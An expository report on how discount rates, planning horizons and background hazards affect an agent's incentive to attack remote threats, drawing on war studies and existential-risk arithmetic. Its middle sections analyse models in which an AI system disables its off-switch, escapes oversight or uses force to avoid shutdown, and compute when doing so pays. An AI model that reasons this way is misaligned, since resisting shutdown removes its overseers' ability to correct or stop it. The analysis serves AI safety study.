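# How Planning Horizon and Discounting Affect an Agent's Drive to Eliminate Remote Threats

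## What planning horizons, discount rates and preventive attacks are

A preventive attack is an attack on a party that may become dangerous later. Whether an agent has reason to make one depends partly on how far ahead it looks and how much weight it gives to later rewards. Suppose an agent earns one unit in every period for as long as it exists, and in each period its neighbour has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it. The agent could destroy the neighbour today, at some loss to itself, and must decide whether to do so.

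The chance that the neighbour strikes is about one in 100,000 over the next ten periods and about one in a thousand over the next thousand. Over a million periods it is about 63 per cent, so an agent that counts on all of them will more likely than not lose some of what it was counting on. The neighbour is the same in each case, so how much of a danger it is to the agent depends on how much of that time matters to the agent.

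### Rewards, discounting and the effective horizon

In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and takes in the results. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes this exchange as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A person, a state or a computer program can fit this description.

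The agent seldom knows what its actions will lead to, so it ranks them by expected value. To calculate an action's expected value, it multiplies the total reward in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. For example, an even chance of ten units of reward or nothing has an expected value of five.

Totals cause trouble when there is no last period. An agent that earns one unit for ever has an infinite total, and so has an agent that earns two, although the second is plainly doing better. The usual remedy is to shrink each reward according to its delay. The textbook treatment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the discounted sum as

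R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ close to zero the agent is short-sighted; with γ close to one it gives later rewards nearly full weight. So long as the rewards have an upper limit and γ is below one, the sum is finite.

The discount rate is 1 − γ, the proportion by which weight falls per period, so a high rate means an impatient agent. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) instead calls γ itself the discount rate, so a high rate there means a patient agent. Many writers on game theory write δ instead of γ.

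If an agent earns one unit per period forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 the stream is worth 100 units now. The same expression roughly measures how far ahead the agent's concern reaches, its *effective horizon*. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) presents it alongside the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is the delay after which half of the total weight is used up.

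| Discount factor γ | Discount rate | Effective horizon (periods) | Half-life (periods) | Weight of a reward 100 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 |

Each nine added to the discount factor, as in going from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies the horizon by ten. A reward a hundred periods away is worth almost nothing to an agent with a factor of 0.9, but about nine-tenths of its face value to an agent with a factor of 0.999.

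Periods beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, a little over a third of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth period. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, in which the effective horizon is the span that holds all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is one per cent, the span at γ = 0.99 is 459 periods. Hutter himself describes the horizon more loosely, writing that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead.

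Changing γ alone can change what an agent does. An agent choosing between one unit now and two units a period later takes the single unit if γ is below 0.5 and waits if γ is above 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in the road with the same switching point, and another example in which the agent goes left when γ is very small, right when γ is intermediate, and left again when γ is very large. Raising γ, which makes the agent more patient, therefore does not always move its behaviour steadily in one direction.

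### Why an agent may neglect the distant future

An agent may do nothing about a danger a hundred periods away because it cares little about rewards that late, even if it foresees the danger perfectly well. Economists call this time preference, and the discount factor γ measures it when nothing else affects γ. At γ = 0.9, the agent gives a loss a hundred periods away about 0.00003 times the weight of a loss today, so better forecasts would not lead it to act.

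An agent's *planning horizon*, T, is the number of future periods it takes into account. Chess programs, for example, traditionally search some number of moves ahead and use a rough estimate for the rest, because a full search would take too long. Every period within the horizon can count in full, so a disaster in period T matters as much as one tomorrow, but a disaster in period T + 1 doesn't count at all. A *myopic agent* is the extreme case, optimising only over the current step or some short, fixed period.

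An agent whose planning horizon moves forward with it can postpone a reward forever. Hutter illustrates this with a prize that the agent can claim only once and that grows the longer it waits. The prize is worth nothing in the first cycle, a half in the second, two-thirds in the third, three-quarters in the fourth, and so on. An agent that considers only the current cycle and the next always finds that next cycle's prize is larger, so it keeps waiting and never collects. With γ = 0.9 and no cut-off, the best plan is to claim the prize in the fourth cycle, and this is still the best plan when that cycle arrives. Discounting by a constant factor keeps an agent to its plans in this way, but the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists and economists report in people does not.

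An agent may also discount future rewards because it might not survive to receive them. Someone who saves nothing for old age may be impatient, or may be seriously ill. Hutter's 2003 article offers survival as one justification for discounting. If an agent has probability γ of surviving each cycle, a reward k cycles away should be weighted by γᵏ, the probability that the agent lives to receive it. Time preference gives the same formula, so a perfectly patient agent with a 1% chance of dying in each period values a steady income the same as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99.

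A mortal agent can lengthen its expected life by removing a source of danger, which makes a steady income worth more to it, whereas an attack would not make an impatient agent any less impatient. An analysis that folds survival into γ and then treats γ as fixed therefore leaves out what the agent could gain by attacking the neighbour. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) keeps survival and impatience separate. It models an AI system that earns a reward at each step, faces a probability p at each step that humans shut it down, and can accept a one-time loss to end that risk. The system's effective discount factor per step is γ(1 − p), which is 0.9801 when γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01. Impatience alone would give the system an effective horizon of 100 steps. The risk of shutdown cuts that to about 50, and the system can regain the lost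 steps by ending the risk.

Readers from machine learning may also mistake the length of a training episode for a horizon. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, such as one game, and it need not match how far ahead the trained agent looks. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which took a step every 0.133 seconds. Its base version had γ = 0.9993, which gives an effective horizon of about three minutes. A game could last tens of thousands of steps, and ten thousand steps already take 22 minutes. When the team resumed training with longer horizons, up to between six and twelve minutes, the agent won more often, though the gains tapered off. A discount factor very close to 1 can therefore still give a horizon of only three minutes if the time steps are short enough.

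A system's goals can also reach past the end of the episode. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit that developers call an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actually pressures the system to care about results. Suppose training rewards a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A system that wants coins only in those ten minutes and one that wants coins for all time may earn the same rewards, in which case the rewards don't favour the shorter goal. What developers call an episode also isn't a reliable guide to the span that training rewards. The report describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could each day take one unit for itself or leave ten for the next day's agent. If the incentivized episode is one day,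 the agent should take the one unit, and agents trained by a standard method did. But some agents trained with Q-learning learned to leave the ten units almost 90 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards on later days.

AI evaluators use "time horizon" for yet another quantity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of the tasks a system can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. This time horizon does not measure how much the system values the future.

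### Threats, and attacks made because of them

The *hazard* of a threat, p, is the probability per period that it ends the agent's stream of rewards. For the neighbour, p is one in a million. The *background hazard*, b, is the probability per period of ruin from everything else, such as illness, accident or other enemies.

A *remote threat* is one that is distant in time, improbable, or both. The neighbour, which could strike tomorrow, is only improbable, while a state that is sure to attack in 500 periods and not before is only distant. Discounting greatly reduces the weight of the distant threat, since at γ = 0.99 a loss 500 periods away keeps less than one per cent of its weight. But it does not reduce the chance that the neighbour strikes in the next period. That chance is negligible only because it is small, and even a tiny probability can dominate an expected value if the loss attached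 to it is large enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Students of war distinguish pre-emptive from preventive attacks by how imminent the feared attack is. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, defines a *pre-emptive attack* as one made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack, with the aim of striking first rather than second. A *preventive attack* responds to a less immediate danger, with the aim of fighting sooner rather than later, usually because the attacker expects the military balance to shift against it. The study's model example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. Its examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive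 ones. Politicians often blur the distinction. The American security strategy of 2002, for example, used the word "preemption" even where no enemy attack was imminent.

RAND classes preemptive and preventive attacks as "anticipatory attacks" and treats them as the ends of a continuum. In its account, the appeal of such an attack depends on how certain it is that the other side will strike if left alone, and on how much better it is to fight now than to let the enemy choose the moment. The threat from the neighbour in the opening case is far from imminent, so an attack on it would be preventive. The case is unusually simple because the neighbour is not arming, the balance of power is not shifting, and the hazard is the same in every period. Any reason the agent has to attack therefore comes entirely from the number of periods over which that small hazard adds up.

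This report uses *precautionary aggression*, which is not an established term, to mean harming or disabling another party because of what it might do later rather than what it is doing now. The term is broader than "anticipatory attack", which suggests armies. It covers both the raid on Osirak and the AI system in Saklakov's model when it disables the people who might one day switch it off.

### Two opposed intuitions

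Many people initially expect far-sighted agents to be peaceful, because they have a long future to lose and a quarrel today can spoil it. Game theorists use the term *shadow of the future* for the weight that parties who expect to meet again give to their later dealings, and a large literature argues that a longer shadow brings more cooperation. In a well-known example from 1984, Robert Axelrod described how First World War units that faced each other in the trenches for long periods came to behave more cooperatively.

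The opposing view is that far-sighted agents will attack whatever endangers their future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), contrasts this view with the literature on cooperation. He considers a state whose rival is growing stronger. The rival may promise to be moderate once it is stronger, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*. A declining state that cares about the next fifty years would have to live under a stronger rival for most of them, so it has more reason to fight while it still has the advantage than a state that cares only about this year. Tingley also notes that "shadow of the future" can mean either how little the parties discount later rewards or how likely they are to meet again, and that scholars have found both hard to measure in real leaders.

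The agent facing a one-in-a-million threat from its neighbour may have many periods still to come, which gives it a reason both to avoid war and to attack. It could lose all those periods in a war, but it could also lose them to the neighbour if it leaves the neighbour alone for long enough.

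## When removing a threat is worth its cost

If the agent could destroy its neighbour without risk or loss, it would gain by doing so as long as it cared at all about the next period. Attacks usually involve some risk or loss, though, so the agent needs to know how much the neighbour's existence lowers the value of its future. It can calculate this by valuing its future with and without the neighbour and taking the difference.

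Suppose the agent earns r units in every period, starting with this one. After each period the threat strikes with probability p, and once it has struck, the agent earns nothing more. The agent is then sure of this period's reward, has a chance of 1 − p of receiving the next one, a chance of (1 − p)² of receiving the one after that, and so on. Each period of delay also multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the endangered stream is worth

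r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

As before, survival and discounting merge into the single factor γ(1 − p).

Without the threat the stream is worth r/(1 − γ). Subtracting one value from the other gives the gain from removing the threat:

r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = rγp / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))).

This *removal value* is the most reward the agent would give up today to remove the threat permanently. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, a safe stream is worth 100 periods of reward and a threatened one about 50.25, so the removal value is about 49.75 periods of reward.

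Dividing the removal value by the value of the safe stream gives the share of its future that the agent loses to the threat:

γp / ((1 − γ) + γp).

This share depends on how the hazard p compares with the discount rate 1 − γ. If the two are equal, the threat reduces the value of a safe future by about half. If the hazard is far below the discount rate, the threat reduces it very little, because the agent gives little weight to rewards as far off as the threat is likely to be.

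### How the removal value grows with the horizon

When p is much smaller than 1 − γ, the removal value is close to rγp/(1 − γ)². The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so the removal value grows with the square of the horizon. This happens because a longer horizon increases both the number of periods in which a strike would matter to the agent and the amount the agent would lose in each strike.

When p is much larger than 1 − γ, the threat will almost certainly strike while the agent still has a lot to lose. However patient the agent is, its endangered stream is worth at most r/p, the reward it expects to collect before the strike. The value of the safe stream grows in proportion to the horizon, and nearly all of that growth adds to the removal value, which therefore depends little on the exact size of p.

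The one-in-a-million neighbour falls on one side or the other depending on who is looking at it.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (periods) | Removal value (periods of reward) | Share of the safe future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | about 9,100 | 9% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
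| 0.9999999 | 10,000,000 | about 9,100,000 | 91% |

An agent with a horizon of a hundred periods would give up less than a fiftieth of one period's reward to destroy the neighbour, while one with a horizon of a million periods would give up half of everything it has. In the upper rows, each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the removal value by about a hundred. The multiple falls to 18 between the last two rows and would approach ten at still longer horizons. If the neighbour became twice as dangerous, the removal value would double for the agent in the first row but rise by only 5 per cent for the agent in the last.

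Research on a different problem in reinforcement learning led to the same formula. The "simulation lemma" limits how far an agent can misjudge its future rewards when its model of the world is slightly wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the largest possible error. Their worst case is a world with two states, where the first gives a reward at every step and the second gives none. The error consists of a small chance of moving permanently from the first to the second. The threatened agent is in the same situation, and if the model's rewards are correct, their limit on the error is exactly the removal value.

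The older version of the lemma gave only the quadratic expression, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes the loss as growing quadratically with the horizon. Lobel and Parr show that this expression is an approximation for small errors and badly overstates the loss when the error is large relative to 1 − γ. It counts the same lost probability again at every step, as if the agent could be destroyed many times. For the neighbour and an agent with γ = 0.9999999, it gives a loss of 100 million periods of reward, although the agent's entire future is worth only ten million.

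### Delayed threats, fixed horizons and attacks that can fail

Patience matters even more when a threat is distant in time than when it is merely improbable. If a threat begins only after D periods, any losses it could cause are D periods further away, so the agent multiplies the value of removing it by γᴰ. For a state that is certain to attack once 500 periods have passed, removal today is worth about 0.65 periods of reward with γ = 0.99 and about 606 with γ = 0.999. This tenfold increase in the horizon raises the removal value more than nine-hundredfold, compared with at most a hundredfold for the neighbour, which could strike at any time.

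An agent may instead count every period up to a fixed horizon T in full and ignore the rest. The threat then has one chance to stop the agent from receiving the second period's reward, two chances to stop the third, and T − 1 chances to stop the last. While pT is small, these add up to a removal value of about

pT(T − 1)/2

periods of reward. The square of the horizon appears again, this time halved, because this agent gives no weight to anything beyond T while a discounting agent with the same effective horizon gives some. Removing the neighbour is worth half a period of reward when T is 1,000 and about 50 periods when T is 10,000. At a million periods pT is no longer small, and the exact value is about 368,000, not the 500,000 that the approximation gives. When T is 1 the removal value is zero: an agent that looks no further than the present period will not pay anything to remove a threat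 that strikes only afterwards.

So far the attack has been certain to work. Suppose it succeeds with probability q and destroys the attacker if it fails, and that it has no other cost. Attacking is then worth qr/(1 − γ) and doing nothing is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), so the agent attacks when

q > (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the share of the agent's safe future that it keeps if it leaves the threat alone. For a hazard of one per cent per period, this share is as follows.

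| Discount factor γ | Value of doing nothing (periods) | Value of a safe future (periods) | Lowest chance of success at which the agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

The most patient agent in the table will attack even if it has a nine-in-ten chance of dying in the attempt, because a one-in-ten chance at a thousand periods of reward is worth more than the 91 or so it expects from doing nothing. As γ approaches one, the chance of success needed to justify attacking approaches zero, so for any fixed hazard and any nonzero chance of success, a sufficiently patient agent will attack. If the hazard is one in a million, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs to be about 99.99 per cent sure of winning, while one with γ = 0.999999 needs only even odds.

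A cost raises the chance of success, q, that the agent needs before it attacks. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, a cost of 20 periods of reward raises it from 50 to 70 per cent. The required chance is lower if a failed attack leaves the agent alive and no worse off than before, because the agent then attacks whenever q times the removal value exceeds the cost. At the same γ and p, a 50 per cent chance of success would then justify a cost of almost 25 periods of reward.

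### An AI system that faces shutdown

Saklakov applies this calculation to an AI system that humans might shut down. The system can "confront" them by disabling its off-switch, escaping oversight or using force. In the model, confrontation always succeeds and has a one-time cost C. The system's incentive to confront, Δ, is the value of confrontation, −C + γr/(1 − γ), minus the value of staying under human control, r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

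The system only has to compare confronting at once with never confronting. Since p and C don't change, a worthwhile confrontation is most valuable before humans have had a chance to act, and one that isn't worthwhile now won't become so later. Saklakov notes that this reasoning would fail if waiting made success more likely or less costly.

Setting Δ to zero and solving for C gives a critical cost, below which the system confronts. Counted in periods of reward, it is

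γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the critical cost is 48.75 periods. For a less patient system in more danger, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it is only 3.74 periods. For a given p and cost, there is also a critical discount factor above which the system confronts the threat. If confrontation has no cost, this factor is (1 − √p)/(1 − p), or about 0.91 at p = 0.01, and it rises towards one as the cost increases.

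These critical costs are exactly one period's reward lower than the removal values, 49.75 and 4.74, because Saklakov lets the system earn r in the first period if it cooperates but not if it confronts. Even a "costless" confrontation therefore forfeits one period of reward. The last column here shows the outcome of each of the six cases in the paper's scenario table if the system still earned that reward when it confronted.

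| γ | p | C | Δ in Saklakov's model | Δ if the system keeps the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | +47.75 | +48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | +0.74 | +1.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | −1.26 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

Only the last case changes sign. A short-sighted system has an even chance of being shut down at every step and can end that risk for free, but it would be worse off doing so. Saklakov labels the system roughly indifferent, although confrontation would lose it a quarter of the value of cooperating, and explains its restraint by its lack of interest in the future. The first period's reward, which it gives up by confronting, explains the restraint better. That forgone reward also produces the critical discount factor of 0.91. At that discount factor, a safe stream of rewards is worth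 11 periods and an endangered one 10, so removing the danger just makes up for the period lost. If the system kept its first reward, a free and certain confrontation would be better than cooperating at every discount factor above zero.

In this model, C is enormous for an aligned system, meaning one whose goals include people's welfare or their right to control it. The C needed to deter a system grows with its horizon, so a finite penalty that deters one system may not deter a more patient one. At p = 0.01, a penalty worth 60 periods of reward deters a system with γ = 0.99, but a system with γ = 0.999 would accept a penalty of up to about 908 periods to remove the threat, and one with γ = 0.9999 up to about 9,900.

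*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2025) also proves, under much looser assumptions, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether someone shuts it down later. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences are complete and consistent in certain ways, not that the hazard is constant or that the discount function takes a particular form. For example, an agent might want to discover facts and prefer finding 101 facts in the second period to finding 50 in the first. If it expects to be shut down after the first period, it will give up those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find 101 later. The theorem also covers agents that would rather be shut down, which will make sacrifices to bring that about.

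Saklakov makes a stronger claim than these thresholds support. The paper calls a system misaligned if its rewards include no penalty for harming or disempowering people, and states that for almost all reward functions such a system gains by taking control sooner or later. All six cases in the scenario table are misaligned in this sense, but in four of them the system does worse by confronting. With a shutdown risk of one in a million per step and zero confrontation cost, the critical discount factor is about 0.999, so a system with γ = 0.99 would not confront. Yet the conclusion says that the incentive arises almost inevitably if the system is patient enough "or perceives even a small risk" of shutdown. A small risk is enough only when the horizon is long and the cost is low by comparison. The abstract posted with the paper more carefully says that a far-sighted system "can have a strong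 takeover incentive unless C is sufficiently large".

The "almost all" comes from theorems on power-seeking, under which optimal agents tend to avoid states that cut off their options. But an agent can want to avoid shutdown without being willing to do whatever it takes to avoid it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that such theorems rest on large assumptions about what agents want and believe. One theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, requires a discount factor close enough to one and assumes that every reward function consistent with a system's training is equally likely to be the one it learned. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible because trained systems do generalize to new situations. He also points out that a shutdown request carries information. An agent that gives some weight to human welfare, even if it is not fully aligned, has reason to take the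 request as a sign that continuing could end badly, and may then prefer to stop. Such an agent fits poorly into Saklakov's two categories.

Saklakov then makes the humans a second player, who can trust the system or shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if Δ is zero or more, because the humans foresee the attack and act before it comes. But Saklakov calculates Δ with a fixed p, although the humans now choose p. If trusting the system means never shutting it down, p is zero, there is no danger to remove, and Δ is −C − r, which is negative for every discount factor. Trust would then be stable if the system could rely on it, but the humans might change their minds. The obstacle to peace in this game is therefore that the humans cannot bind themselves, which is the commitment problem Tingley describes between states.

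### Lasting damage, retaliation and bargains

The removal value is compared with a one-time loss, but wars also do lasting damage, which matters more to a far-sighted agent than to a short-sighted one. If an attack permanently lowers the agent's income by some fraction, the agent gains only if that fraction is smaller than the share of its discounted future reward that it would have lost to the threat. For the one-in-a-million neighbour and γ = 0.9999, that share is one per cent. This agent would give up as much as 99 periods of reward for a clean removal, but it should not attack if fighting would permanently lower its income by two per cent. With lasting damage, a longer horizon still favours attack, but the case for attacking grows at most in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square.

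The formula also assumes that one attack ends the danger and that nothing else could destroy the agent. Other hazards would lower the removal value, since the agent might die from one of them before the neighbour struck. Because p and C are constant, the formula excludes attackers whose chances improve while they wait and rivals that are growing stronger, although fear of a strengthening rival is the usual reason for a preventive attack.

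Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, drop the assumption that the attacker always wins. They consider AI systems strong enough that people cannot reliably switch them off but not so strong that they could safely fight people. Humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each receives 3,000, and if both attack, each receives 1,000. If only one side attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives zero. These payoffs account for wasted resources, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack. That risk also gives a side that attacks a reason to disable the other permanently.

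Each side still does better by attacking, whatever the other does, because 5,000 beats 3,000 and 1,000 beats zero. Costs and risks of this size therefore do not bring peace. But this result depends on the order of the payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein say other reasonable models would order them differently. Their game also has no discount factor, so a longer horizon would change the payoffs instead, by raising the value of surviving with no rival relative to the cost of the fight.

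An agent that can bargain may be able to reduce a threat without attacking. At γ = 0.99, an agreement that cut the hazard from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would lower the value of removing the threat from 49.75 periods to about 9. An attack that sacrificed 20 periods of value would therefore be worthwhile before the agreement but not after it.

Whether the two sides can agree depends on how much they have to divide. Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, while people go on exploiting their labour. If this moves 1,500 units from the humans to the AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying rather than 1,000 by rebelling, and the humans get 3,500 by exploiting them rather than 3,000 by leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and the humans more than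 3,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour rights to own property and make contracts, because trade adds to the total and makes each side worth more to the other alive.

Suppose trade with the neighbour adds a fraction s to the agent's income in every period and would end if the agent destroyed the neighbour. By the removal formula, even an attack that costs nothing and is certain to succeed leaves the agent worse off if s is greater than γp/(1 − γ). Against a hazard of one in a million, an agent with γ = 0.9999 is better off not attacking if trade adds more than 1 per cent to its income. Against a hazard of one per cent, the threshold is 9 per cent for an agent with γ = 0.9, 99 per cent for one with γ = 0.99, and about ten times the agent's income without trade for one with γ = 0.999.

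## How other dangers and the form of discounting change the answer

So far, only the neighbour could destroy the agent. Suppose the agent also faces a background hazard b, independent of the neighbour. The probability of surviving this hazard multiplies the discount factor as before, so replacing γ with γ(1 − b) in the removal formula gives the value of removing the neighbour's threat while the background hazard remains.

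Background hazard works like extra impatience, and even a small amount can greatly reduce the value of removing a threat. For an agent with γ = 0.999 and a threat with p = 0.001, removal is worth about 500 periods of reward if there are no other dangers, but only about 7.5 with a background hazard of b = 0.01. That hazard shortens the effective horizon from 1,000 periods to 91, a factor of about 11, while the value of removal falls by a factor of about 67.

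In a dangerous world, more patience gives an agent little more reason to attack. With a background hazard of one per cent per period, even an agent that did not discount at all could expect to collect only about 100 periods of reward, and removing the threat would be worth about 9 periods to it.

### All of the threats or none of them

Some of the background hazard may come from other threats that the agent could also remove. Suppose the agent has ten neighbours, each posing a hazard of 0.001, and faces no other danger. With γ = 0.999, the value of its future depends on how many neighbours are left.

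| Neighbours left | Value of the future (periods) | Gain from removing one more (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 9 |
| 9 | 100 | 11 |
| 5 | 167 | 33 |
| 2 | 334 | 167 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | – |

Each removal makes the next one worth more, because the agent is more likely to live long enough to benefit. If destroying a neighbour means giving up 50 periods of reward, destroying just one gains only 9 periods in return, but destroying all ten gives up 500 and gains 909. The agent does best to destroy all ten if it gives up less than about 91 periods per neighbour, and to destroy none if it gives up more. An agent that considered its neighbours one at a time would attack none of them unless it had to give up only about 9 periods for each.

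Attacking every neighbour makes sense only if doing so removes nearly all the danger the agent faces. If the agent also faces an unavoidable one per cent hazard, destroying all ten neighbours gains it only 43 periods. That is less than the 50 periods it gives up to destroy each one, so it should leave them alone. The calculation also assumes that the surviving neighbours do not react to the first attack, though real rivals might.

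Economists have studied the same effect in health. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that protection against one disease is worth little to someone who will probably die of another, so a programme that controls one disease gives people more reason to guard against the rest. They found evidence of this effect between biologically unrelated causes of death in data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. Chang built on this work by looking for the conditions under which health investments reinforce one another, and concluded that where those conditions fail, some investments may replace others.

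### Catastrophes that leave survivors poorer

Martin and Pindyck (2015), however, find in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, should often avert only some of them, even when averting each one would be worth its cost if it were the only danger.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption at that date. If only one were coming, society would give up to 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. With both coming, it would give up to 40 per cent to avert one, but only up to 60 per cent to avert both, which is less than twice as much. If averting each costs 35 per cent, the best choice is to avert exactly one.

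Background danger therefore raises the value of averting a catastrophe in this example, whereas it lowers the removal value in the removal model. The results differ because Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors. A second catastrophe leaves society with less to protect, but it also makes society poorer, so each remaining unit of consumption matters more. The second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion, η, which measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as society grows richer, is above one, as they assume. An agent destroyed by a threat has no remaining consumption to value more highly. If η is zero, consumption does not grow, and each catastrophe takes everything, their formula for welfare becomes one divided by the sum of the discount rate and the total hazard, which is the removal model in continuous time.

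Their general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply, when both are measured in utility, because every sacrifice leaves society poorer and makes the next one more painful. Suppose there are many small catastrophes, and society would give up 2 per cent of consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each one costs 1.5 per cent. Society should avert about 17 of them if η is 2 and about 9 if η is 3.

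Averting catastrophes in order of importance can also go wrong. In another example, society faces three catastrophes. If it could avert only one, the first would be by far the best choice. Averting all three would be better still, but the best option is to avert the other two and accept the first.

The agent with ten neighbours would still destroy all of them or none if it paid for its attacks with a share of its income, provided it valued every unit of reward equally. If each attack permanently cost a tenth of its income, destroying one neighbour would leave it slightly worse off, while destroying all ten would nearly quadruple the value of its future. Martin and Pindyck's advice to stop partway depends on each sacrifice hurting more than the last, and it applies better when enemies could impoverish the agent than when they could destroy it.

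### High risk that continues, and risk that falls

Philosophers have used similar arithmetic to ask how much humanity should do to prevent its own extinction. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk usually weakens the case for prevention, although many people assume the opposite.

A simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord gives every century of human existence the same value and the same risk of extinction. It has no discounting, so only the risk limits the value of the future. The expected value of the future is equal to that of four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

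Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth at most one extra century. Cutting every century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

The agent with one neighbour would also gain far more from removing it permanently than temporarily. With γ = 0.999, p = 0.001 and no background hazard, making the neighbour harmless for one period is worth about half a period of reward, a thousandth of the value of removing it for good. An attack may therefore be worth very little if the enemy can recover from it.

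Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by one per cent of its existing level. Under one of their three estimates of that risk, the programme would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saved. They left out the other ways humanity might die out, which Thorstad (2023) takes into account in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost per life-year rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the total is one per cent, the cost is again $18 to $50. Dividing the total risk by 20 makes the programme about 400 times as valuable, because its value grows with the square of the horizon.

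The usual reply is that the risk will fall. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan have defended the view that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. If the later risk is only 0.01 per cent, it is worth about 160. These large values depend on the dangerous period being short. If it lasts twenty centuries, the 16 falls to 0.4, because humanity probably won't survive until the risk falls.

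The same reply applies to the agent. With γ = 0.999, p = 0.001 and a permanent background hazard of one per cent, removing the threat is worth 7.5 periods. Removing it today is worth about 300 periods if the background hazard disappears after 50 periods, but only about 10 if the hazard disappears after 500.

Thorstad doubts that humanity's risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future more dangerous. The strongest opposing argument discussed in *High risk, low reward* is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But that model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who fear engineered diseases or AI think the danger comes from technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, technology for deflecting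 asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

An online essay, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that the argument needs only a modest chance that the risk will fall, not confidence that it will. On Thorstad's own figures, a one-in-ten chance of the most favourable case above makes a one-tenth cut in this century's risk worth about 16 centuries in expectation. This is a good reply to anyone who merely doubts that the future will be safer. It is weaker when the chance is very small, because the whole value of the cut then comes from an outcome that almost certainly will not happen.

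### Discounting by an agent that does not know the hazard

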